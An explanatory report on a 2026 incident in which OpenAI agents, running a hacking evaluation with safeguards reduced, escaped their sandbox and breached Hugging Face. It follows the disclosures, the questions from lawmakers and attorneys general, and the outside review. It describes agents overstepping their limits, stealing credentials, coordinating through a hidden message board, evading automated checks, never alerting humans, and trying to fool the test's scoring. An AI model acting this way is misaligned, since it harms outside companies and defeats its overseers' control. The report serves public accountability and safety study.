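# Senator Hawley's Sixteen Questions to OpenAI about the Hugging Face Breach

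## The July 2026 breach and how it came to light

On September 9, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Subcommittee on Disaster Management, wrote to Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. He was opening an investigation into a July break-in by OpenAI's models at another company, Hugging Face, and wanted documents and answers to 16 questions by October 1, Deccan Chronicle reported. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" in its published report on the breach.

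By then the public had known of the breach for eight weeks. It had learned the facts in stages, some from the victim and some from the company responsible.

### The companies and the test

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, keeps its models closed, so customers can use them but cannot inspect or copy them. Hugging Face, a New York startup, runs a site where developers publish AI models and datasets for anyone to examine, modify and build upon, as NPR explained in *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The site also hosts material for testing AI models, which is why the company became a target.

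The intruders were AI agents. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* defines an agent as a program that can make decisions and carry out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent runs a command, reads the result, and tries something else, and it may continue this way for days.

Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests what the model can do and uses the results to decide which safeguards the public version needs, according to the technical report the company published in August. One of these tests, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The public versions of OpenAI's models refuse many hacking requests, and separate filters block others. With those protections on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the safeguards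 blocked it. In the second case, anyone who got around the safeguards could still use the skill. OpenAI therefore ran ExploitGym with the filters off and the model's refusals reduced.

That makes containment especially important. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a set of closed-off computers with no direct internet access and a single internal service for fetching software packages. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared the arrangement for NPR to telling a student to do bad things, locking the room and leaving for the weekend. In July the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company, as KQED noted in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped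 Past California's AI Law*.

### Hugging Face's notice of July 16

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach publicly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that earlier that week the company had detected an intruder in part of its production infrastructure, the live systems that run its service. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services use to log in to one another. Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and had checked that its published software was clean. It did not yet know whether the breach had affected customer or partner data. It had closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing credentials and reported the breach to law enforcement.

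Companies publish notices like this fairly often, but this one was unusual because Hugging Face attributed the whole campaign, "end to end", to an autonomous AI agent system, drawing on a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. Earlier attackers had used AI for parts of an attack, such as writing code or phishing emails, as Axios noted in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

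Hugging Face could not tell whose agent it was. The attacker might have stripped the restrictions from a commercial model or used an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. After OpenAI came forward, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, wrote that the agent's sophistication had made his team suspect a "frontier lab", one of the few companies building the most advanced models. Fox Business carried his post in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The July 16 notice contains no hint of that suspicion.

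When Hugging Face's staff gave the attack logs to leading commercial models to analyse, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. The attacking models, meanwhile, had been running with reduced safeguards. Delangue took this as a case for unrestricted open models. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expected governments to restrict such models, and argued that they would then owe companies protection. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes both men.

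### OpenAI's admission of July 21

Five days later, OpenAI identified itself as the source. OpenAI (2026) wrote that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the incident, including GPT-5.6 Sol, generally released on July 9, and an unnamed pre-release model that was "even more capable". The models had been working on ExploitGym, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that Altman had called it "a significant security incident" on social media. Delangue thanked OpenAI for its help and wrote that he strongly believed the company had meant no harm.

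It was OpenAI's second such disclosure in two days. On July 20, the company said it had paused a different pre-release model after that model escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI's July 21 post said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but did not say when. Three days later Reuters reported, in an account carried by CTech, that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, dates the internal alert to July 19 and says OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had gone public. The July statement is accurate about activity inside OpenAI's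 own network, but a reader could easily have thought it meant that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face, which it had not.

### The addition of July 28

On July 27, Hugging Face published a long technical timeline. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison praised it as extremely detailed. A day later, OpenAI added seven bullet points above its original post. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

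One of the seven expanded the known scope of the incident. OpenAI now wrote that during the Hugging Face attack its models had also got into four accounts on four other services, using login details already exposed on the internet, and that they had entered a few more accounts during other tests. The models had relayed traffic through one of the four accounts and stored data in another. They had only read from the other two, which OpenAI said played no part in the attack. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) did not make this distinction in a letter of July 31, which described the models as having compromised the accounts "in pursuit of gaining access to Hugging Face". By OpenAI's account, that description fits only two of the four.

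OpenAI did not name the services. Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, came forward the same day. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked the assets of one of its customers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Axios counted Modal as the second company hacked, but on July 29 Hugging Face amended its timeline to clarify that the agent had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. A Modal customer had left an application open to the public, and the agent had used it as a base.

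OpenAI also tried to settle worries about the unnamed model, saying it was an internal research prototype that the company had never meant to release and had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. The company had still not published a full list of the models involved. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told Fortune the week before that "we mentioned two of them", but did not elaborate.

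### What the agents took

Hugging Face's timeline covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, most of which failed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the company's summary, which interprets the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. The customer content the agent accessed fits that interpretation, since it consisted of five datasets whose names and files all suggest a connection to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The only customer records it read were operational data about search queries. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that the agent ran every potentially destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

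The count of five datasets covers only customer content, and the agents reached further into Hugging Face itself. In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that they had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and taken credentials for several internal systems, including its staff messaging platform. They had also altered a private code repository, although the change never went into a release. Agents had copied some of the private test data into a public dataset. The altered repository supports Dubach's caution, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, that a finding that no unauthorised software shipped does not establish that the intruder lacked the access to change it.

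The documented harm to Hugging Face was stolen credentials and code, some exposed data, and the cleanup work. The company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face had written of "the agent", but Redwood Research, which investigated with the research group METR, later counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

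### Blame, and the calls for detail

No law obliged OpenAI to tell the public any of this. According to KQED, California's frontier AI law, in force since January, requires large developers to notify a state office only of critical safety incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI could therefore choose what to publish and how to describe it, and several people objected to its description.

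Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that saying an AI had "gone rogue" drew blame away from OpenAI, since people there had chosen to turn the safeguards off. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, made the same complaint in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that OpenAI was blaming the model when it could have said that it had botched an experiment.

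Cools overreached when he went on to argue that the AI had merely followed its instructions. Those instructions covered hacking inside the test, and nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. Shea-Blymyer said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. But a developer can still be at fault for letting out an agent that acts on its own, so the first half of Cools's objection stands. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made that objection more specific, telling Straight Arrow that OpenAI had reduced the guardrails, run the models in a badly built sandbox and then failed to watch them closely enough to shut them down. The August disclosures support him at least on the monitoring, since OpenAI conceded that one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet as early as late May.

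Legal responsibility was less clear. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. Hutchins thought intent would be the obstacle, because the offence requires hacking knowingly.

In July, outsiders could investigate little of this because OpenAI held most of the evidence. Hugging Face had reconstructed the agents' commands from logs it recovered during its response, but it could not see what had happened inside the test environment or what OpenAI's staff had known. Helen Toner, executive director of the Georgetown center and a former member of OpenAI's board, called on the company to share "far more details", in comments that Forlini (2026) gathered in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. She also wanted to know more about how AI companies use their models internally, beyond pre-release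 tests. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking, or whether the agents working under it had drifted from its goals. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

OpenAI initially disclosed little about the incident. At a press round table on July 23, Brockman dodged questions about it, saying the company was still investigating. The next day, a spokesperson promised a technical report "for everyone" after the review but gave no date. The company later said the report would come in "the coming weeks", and on July 29 it added that METR and Greenblatt's organisation, Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings separately.

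## What lawmakers and state attorneys general asked for in July and August

On July 29, before OpenAI had released the technical report it had promised, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called for a hearing on the breach, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. Two days later, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen and dozens of other organisations urged Congress to open an investigation immediately. They also asked lawmakers to consider binding safety rules, arguing that voluntary commitments had failed.

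### The Ogles and Ramirez briefing request

The first formal request from Congress is also dated July 31. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, sent Altman a joint letter asking for a briefing, which companies often give lawmakers in private. The committee's Democrats published the letter, but Ogles's signature comes first.

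Ogles and Ramirez asked how the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and why the company had apparently failed to notice this in real time. They also noted that guardrails can fail to stop attackers and still hinder defenders, as Hugging Face had found.

Ogles and Ramirez did not ask for documents or submit a list of questions. Their letter sets no date for the briefing, although the August 3 announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), says they wanted it "as soon as possible". It is unclear whether the briefing took place. Because it would have been private, the public would have learned what was said only if someone who attended chose to describe it.

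### The letter from 15 states

On August 3 the attorneys general of 15 states also wrote to Altman. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies under its consumer-protection laws. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, organised the letter. The attorneys general of Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Alabama, Florida, South Carolina, Pennsylvania, Indiana, Kansas, Nebraska, Montana, Idaho, Utah and Missouri, Hawley's state, also signed it.

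In a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep its records. They did not ask it to publish anything or hand anything over, though Bird presented the letter as a demand for transparency. In her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), she complained that OpenAI had "downplayed the severity of this breach" and had been vague in public.

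The attorneys general asked for 11 categories of material. Four concern the breach: the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, the pre-release model, and the company's internal review and public statements. Another covers the other online accounts that OpenAI's models had entered with exposed login details. The rest extend well beyond July and include every test that prompts OpenAI's models to attempt advanced hacking, any earlier case in which a model got into a computer system without permission, the company's policies for keeping tests safe, any complaint or recommendation about extra safeguards, and all material about the staff involved. They also include a category based on a Reuters report, covering notes that an agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself with instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints.

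The letter set no deadline because OpenAI did not have to deliver anything. But it put the company on notice that litigation might follow, and a court can penalise a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect any employee who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and that it stop all internal tests that push its models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them responsibly. If OpenAI had stopped these tests but kept releasing models, it would have known less about which safeguards those models needed. The letter does not address this problem. Pausing releases as well would have avoided it, but the attorneys general asked only for a pause on the tests.

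One of the signatories, Alabama attorney general Steve Marshall, announced on August 24 that he had issued a subpoena, a court-enforceable order to produce records or testify. He wanted to establish whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Priest, 2026). The subpoena covers all potentially relevant documents, data and information.

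California's experience suggests that a subpoena may not be enough. The state had not signed the August letter, but it ran its own inquiry and sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges the company answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who described the company's effort since the breach as "extensive and transparent" and said it would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

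### The 42-state inquiry

An investigation of OpenAI by 42 attorneys general began before the breach, though some accounts include it in the pressure on the company afterward. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) described the investigation on June 13, almost four weeks before the agents' first recorded action against Hugging Face. New York's attorney general had served a subpoena on June 12 for documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health and other consumer data, its treatment of children and older people, and its models and internal policies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was cooperating, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

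The 42-state inquiry is broader than the letter from the 15 states, but it is not a response to the same event. The attorneys general could have added the breach to the inquiry later, since the New York subpoena already covered models and internal policies, but there is no public sign that they did. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed its users, according to the Associated Press. It is unclear whether those suits grew out of the inquiry.

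The number can cause confusion because a coalition of 42 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies in December 2025 about chatbots that harmed vulnerable people (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). That letter was not about agents breaking out of tests either.

### Casar's 23 questions

On August 10, Casar and 28 other House Democrats, with Doris Matsui of California as co-leader, wrote to Altman and gave him until August 24 to reply. Their letter was far more detailed than any earlier request. The text published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) contains 23 questions, as the press reported, and 33 lettered sub-questions.

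The signatories also wanted OpenAI to publish its logs, the detailed records of what its agents had done. Unlike Hugging Face's timeline, the logs would cover the test environment, and outsiders could use them to check OpenAI's summary.

Many of the questions concern details missing from the July disclosures. Casar and his colleagues asked for a timeline, the name and version of each model involved, and what each had done. They also asked whether OpenAI had monitored the agents, whether anyone had warned it of the risk, and whether it had told the makers of the affected software and the federal cybersecurity agency about the new vulnerabilities its models had found. They requested the exact task prompt, the scoring incentives and the models' reasoning traces, which are the text a model produces as it works through a problem. Those traces might show whether the agents had considered hiding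 their activity or avoiding shutdown.

Other questions concern whether the breach was part of a wider problem. The letter cites two more incidents that became public on August 4. During tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol twice took unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, had seen models reach the internet after being told they had no access to it. The lawmakers therefore asked how often in the past year a model working inside OpenAI had exceeded its authorised limits, in any kind of work, and how many of those events the company had disclosed.

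The most pointed question concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for classifying dangerous abilities in its models and matching safeguards to them. According to the letter, OpenAI admitted in February 2026 that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, a model's ability to keep working on its own over long periods. That same month, it released a model it rated as high risk for cybersecurity without some of the safeguards the framework prescribed. It justified this by saying the model lacked long-range autonomy. If that account is right, OpenAI relied on the absence of an ability it could not reliably measure, months before its agents spent days attacking another company in July.

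Casar sent a similar letter to Anthropic, a rival AI company that had disclosed its own incidents. In a separate letter the same day, he, Ramirez and 17 other Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to arrange open hearings with the chief executives of both companies, MeriTalk reported. Common Dreams described the request as a call for the executives to testify under oath.

### OpenAI's reply and Casar's answer

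OpenAI answered on August 31, a week late and five days after it published the August report. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates the reply to September 2, but that is the day Casar responded to it.

OpenAI told the lawmakers that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) adds that the company promised to monitor its models' tool use and actions more closely, and said it had restricted internet access during safety tests. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in its own report, and that people still decided whether to pause an agent.

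OpenAI referred the lawmakers to already public material for the facts of the breach and did not supply the logs. According to Casar, the material consisted of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 6, the August report, the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

"Your response was insufficient," Casar (2026) wrote back on September 2. He did not accept the outside review as a substitute for the logs, since OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them only six days of supervised access. He then listed nine matters from his August letter on which he still had no answer:

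- how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing (a footnote in the reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June but gave no count);
- the reported disconnection of monitoring systems in earlier tests, which no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied;
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began;
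- how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed;
- whether OpenAI had shared information about the breach with law enforcement or any government agency;
- the task prompt and scoring incentives, which the published reports describe but do not reproduce;
- whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action the models took, and how it could be sure;
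- what had become of the credentials and data that the models took;
- whether OpenAI would guarantee that nothing similar could happen again, and whether it would pursue AI that improves itself before it had the guardrails to do so.

Some of these complaints are stronger than others. No developer could honestly give the guarantee that Casar wanted, so we can infer little from OpenAI's silence on it. There may also be good reasons not to publish raw logs of a successful attack, which could contain stolen credentials and methods that other attackers could copy. But OpenAI could still have offered lawmakers an edited version or a private reading.

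The missing counts are harder to defend, because a figure for past escapes would help lawmakers judge whether the July breach was an exception and would give an attacker nothing to use. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI officials later told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, Smalley reported. It is unclear whether OpenAI had that tally in August.

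Rep. Casar called both OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies insufficient, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Both companies had withheld their logs, and he accused Anthropic, but not OpenAI, of failing to fully answer most of his questions. He gave both companies until September 15 to improve their replies and told OpenAI that he also expected it to release its future findings. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

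### Republicans who acted before Hawley

Republicans in Congress were already pressing for action before Hawley's investigation became public. Ogles, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee, had signed the first formal request almost six weeks earlier. Within days of OpenAI's admission, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had joined the California Democrat Ted Lieu in proposing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's office. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* was therefore wrong about Congress when it argued that the pressure on OpenAI had come from Democrats and state law officers until Hawley made it bipartisan.

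All 15 attorneys general who signed the August 3 letter are Republicans, as Whitford (2026) noted in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*. Republicans had already demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, and one of them had issued a subpoena, before Hawley wrote to Altman.

Hawley's letter was a new kind of pressure from Republicans in Congress. Ogles had asked for a conversation, with no questions and no date, and Moran had proposed a law. Casar, a Democrat, had asked for records by a fixed day, but his party was in the minority in the House, so he and his co-signatories could not issue a subpoena if OpenAI refused. Hawley also set a deadline for documents and answers, but he chaired a subcommittee in a Senate that his party controlled.

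## What OpenAI's August report disclosed and what it withheld

Hawley complained about redactions in material released on August 26, two weeks before his letter. That day OpenAI published the technical report it had promised in July and a shorter post summarising it. The outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out at the same time. OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and the review to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

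The August report shows that OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions since May, and that its staff noticed parts of this three times before the attack began. In July, the breach had looked like a sudden escape during a single test.

### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI dates the first entry on the message board to May 12. An agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package service asking for it. Many agents shared that service, and others found the note and began leaving their own. Agents had written files there since at least April 20, but OpenAI lists no messages before May 12.

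The agents also used other people's Hugging Face credentials about eight weeks before they broke into the company's servers in July. On May 13, one agent searched Hugging Face's site for the same missing file, using a stranger's access token that was already exposed online. On May 26, agents used more exposed tokens to create a repository there and to set up a small application that relayed their web traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May 26 activity to the July attack.

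By May 26 agents had also found a flaw in the package service that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say what it did with the information.

The second warning came a month later. On June 26 agents gained administrator access to the package service, and the next day a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

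On July 4 the agents generated so much traffic that the package service went down. Responders investigated on July 5 and found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it on July 6 and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that time, yet its responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Both statements can be true if the on-call staff never passed on what they had found, in which case the failure lay in OpenAI's internal reporting as much as in its software. The summary post mentions the late-May observation and the July 5 incident but omits the June 27 alert, so someone who read only the post would not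 learn that responders had seen the message board and let the run continue.

OpenAI says the tests resumed on July 7. METR gives July 8 as the start of the experiments in one passage, but according to its detailed chronology, OpenAI approved the restart on July 7 and the first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC that day. July 7 is therefore the better date. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, roughly three hours after those first runs began.

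### The attack and its discovery

Agents set up a new message board on July 8. OpenAI says that on July 10 one of them found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them for the others. On July 11 agents used such credentials to access secrets on Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They were still using stolen credentials on July 13, when they downloaded private code and altered a repository, so reports that this activity ended on July 12 are off by a day.

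The attack weakened considerably before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack that METR had identified. The reviewers thought an outside process had probably ended those runs but did not know why. OpenAI's documents do not mention the stoppage. A scheduled limit could explain it, but so could a decision by someone at OpenAI, which would raise the question of what that person knew a week before the company's official detection date.

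The remaining agents then turned back to OpenAI's network. On July 19 agents took full control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next major model, Astra, and reused keys that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The activity did set off the alert that led to the discovery. The agents read the secrets between that alert, at 12:03 UTC, and 17:37, when staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

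On July 17, the day after Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies realised from this that they were investigating the same incident.

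OpenAI shut down the runs of the main model's family by July 23. On July 29 it found and shut down one more copy from that family, a day after telling the public that it had deactivated the model responsible.

### OpenAI's explanation and promised remedies

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour partly to the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may have no solution. These 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The main model's training had also made it unusually persistent. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards during training for cheating or for probing systems they were not supposed to touch. Such behaviour became more common over at least one of the training runs that produced the main model.

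OpenAI did not run its automated monitors on these tests, although it already used them to read the reasoning traces of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate after studying exactly what the agents had done. Even with an alert, OpenAI might not have stopped the agents. It received one on June 27 and let the run continue.

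The company's plan has four parts. To contain its agents, OpenAI is moving risky code into more isolated virtual machines, behind two separate network barriers and with no direct or indirect route to the internet. It now requires that reasoning traces be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools in training or testing. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

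OpenAI also promises to change its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Finally, it is writing clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Of these changes, the staff rules address the failures of June and July most directly.

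Some of this work was unfinished when the August report came out. Under the repeated heading "Changes made", OpenAI lists tools that it "is developing", such as one for halting a given type of test across the whole company. It was also working on a system to end a test automatically when nobody answers an alert. The plan has no completion dates.

OpenAI paused a form of training on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August, according to its summary post.

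### What the outside reviewers saw

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate.

OpenAI had planned only a single two-day visit. It first gave the reviewers about 80 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what individual agents did, and later added about 200 more. After the second visit, the reviewers warned that these transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated their calculation on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts covers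 a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between July 7 and July 13.

Under the original terms, the reviewers would have worked from less than a third of the evidence. OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming the gap and filling it, since it could have refused.

Accounts differ on the period the review covers. Casar gave it as June 26 to July 13, while Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, referred to a single week of data. METR explains that OpenAI set the formal window at June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records date from July 7 or later. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the rebuild of July 6. For the rest of that earlier period, they had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, calls July 7 to 13 the period that OpenAI had defined,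 which is accurate for the evidence but not for the formal scope.

In those records, the reviewers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unnamed internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own documents omit the number of agents that took part.

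The agents' reasoning traces often show them recognising that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. When agents tried to avoid detection, they were mostly trying to evade automated checks and only rarely people.

The reviewers disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI's August report describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, much as Hugging Face did in July. But according to Greenblatt, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within about four hours of setting up the message board. They held those answers back because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to reject anything obtained by the wrong route. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn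 how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on July 9 and received full marks. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary post that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score". Guarding the answer key better may not be enough to prevent this behavior, because the agents kept going after they had the answers.

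The reviewers could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an act was malicious or deceptive, though it was plainly both. The reviewers did not catch the model lying but said they might not have noticed if it had lied.

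The reviewers also could not question or run new experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had closed even to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it.

### The dispute over the review's terms

The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, why they did it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

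The agreement excluded much of what Congress and the state attorneys general wanted to know. The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage, the quality of the company's investigation or its planned remedies. They also could not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had developed in training. The July 19 takeover of OpenAI's research cluster fell outside the dates the agreement covered.

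METR had set out a more ambitious standard shortly before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation would trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The August review is the narrower kind, and nobody outside OpenAI has published a full investigation.

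OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from what the reviewers published, except general descriptions of the scope and terms of their work. It returned several drafts with comments and cuts. METR discloses that the reviewers worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

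Like Casar, some readers on the forum LessWrong objected to such limits. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, they complained about the small team, the short period and the use of a model implicated in the attack to analyse it. One wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could cut what it disliked and decline to invite the reviewers next time. This commenter praised the reviewers' work, blamed OpenAI for the terms and drew a comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes and does not need an airline's permission to publish. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the reviewers return to investigate further, and that a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

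The published review contradicts OpenAI on the motive for the attack, gives figures that OpenAI left out and documents how incomplete the first data were. The critics are right that a company with a veto over the text can shape what outsiders learn, but a company set on hiding bad news would probably have cut those passages. The list of questions restricted the review more, because the reviewers could not gather evidence on the subjects it excluded.

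### Testing the redaction complaint

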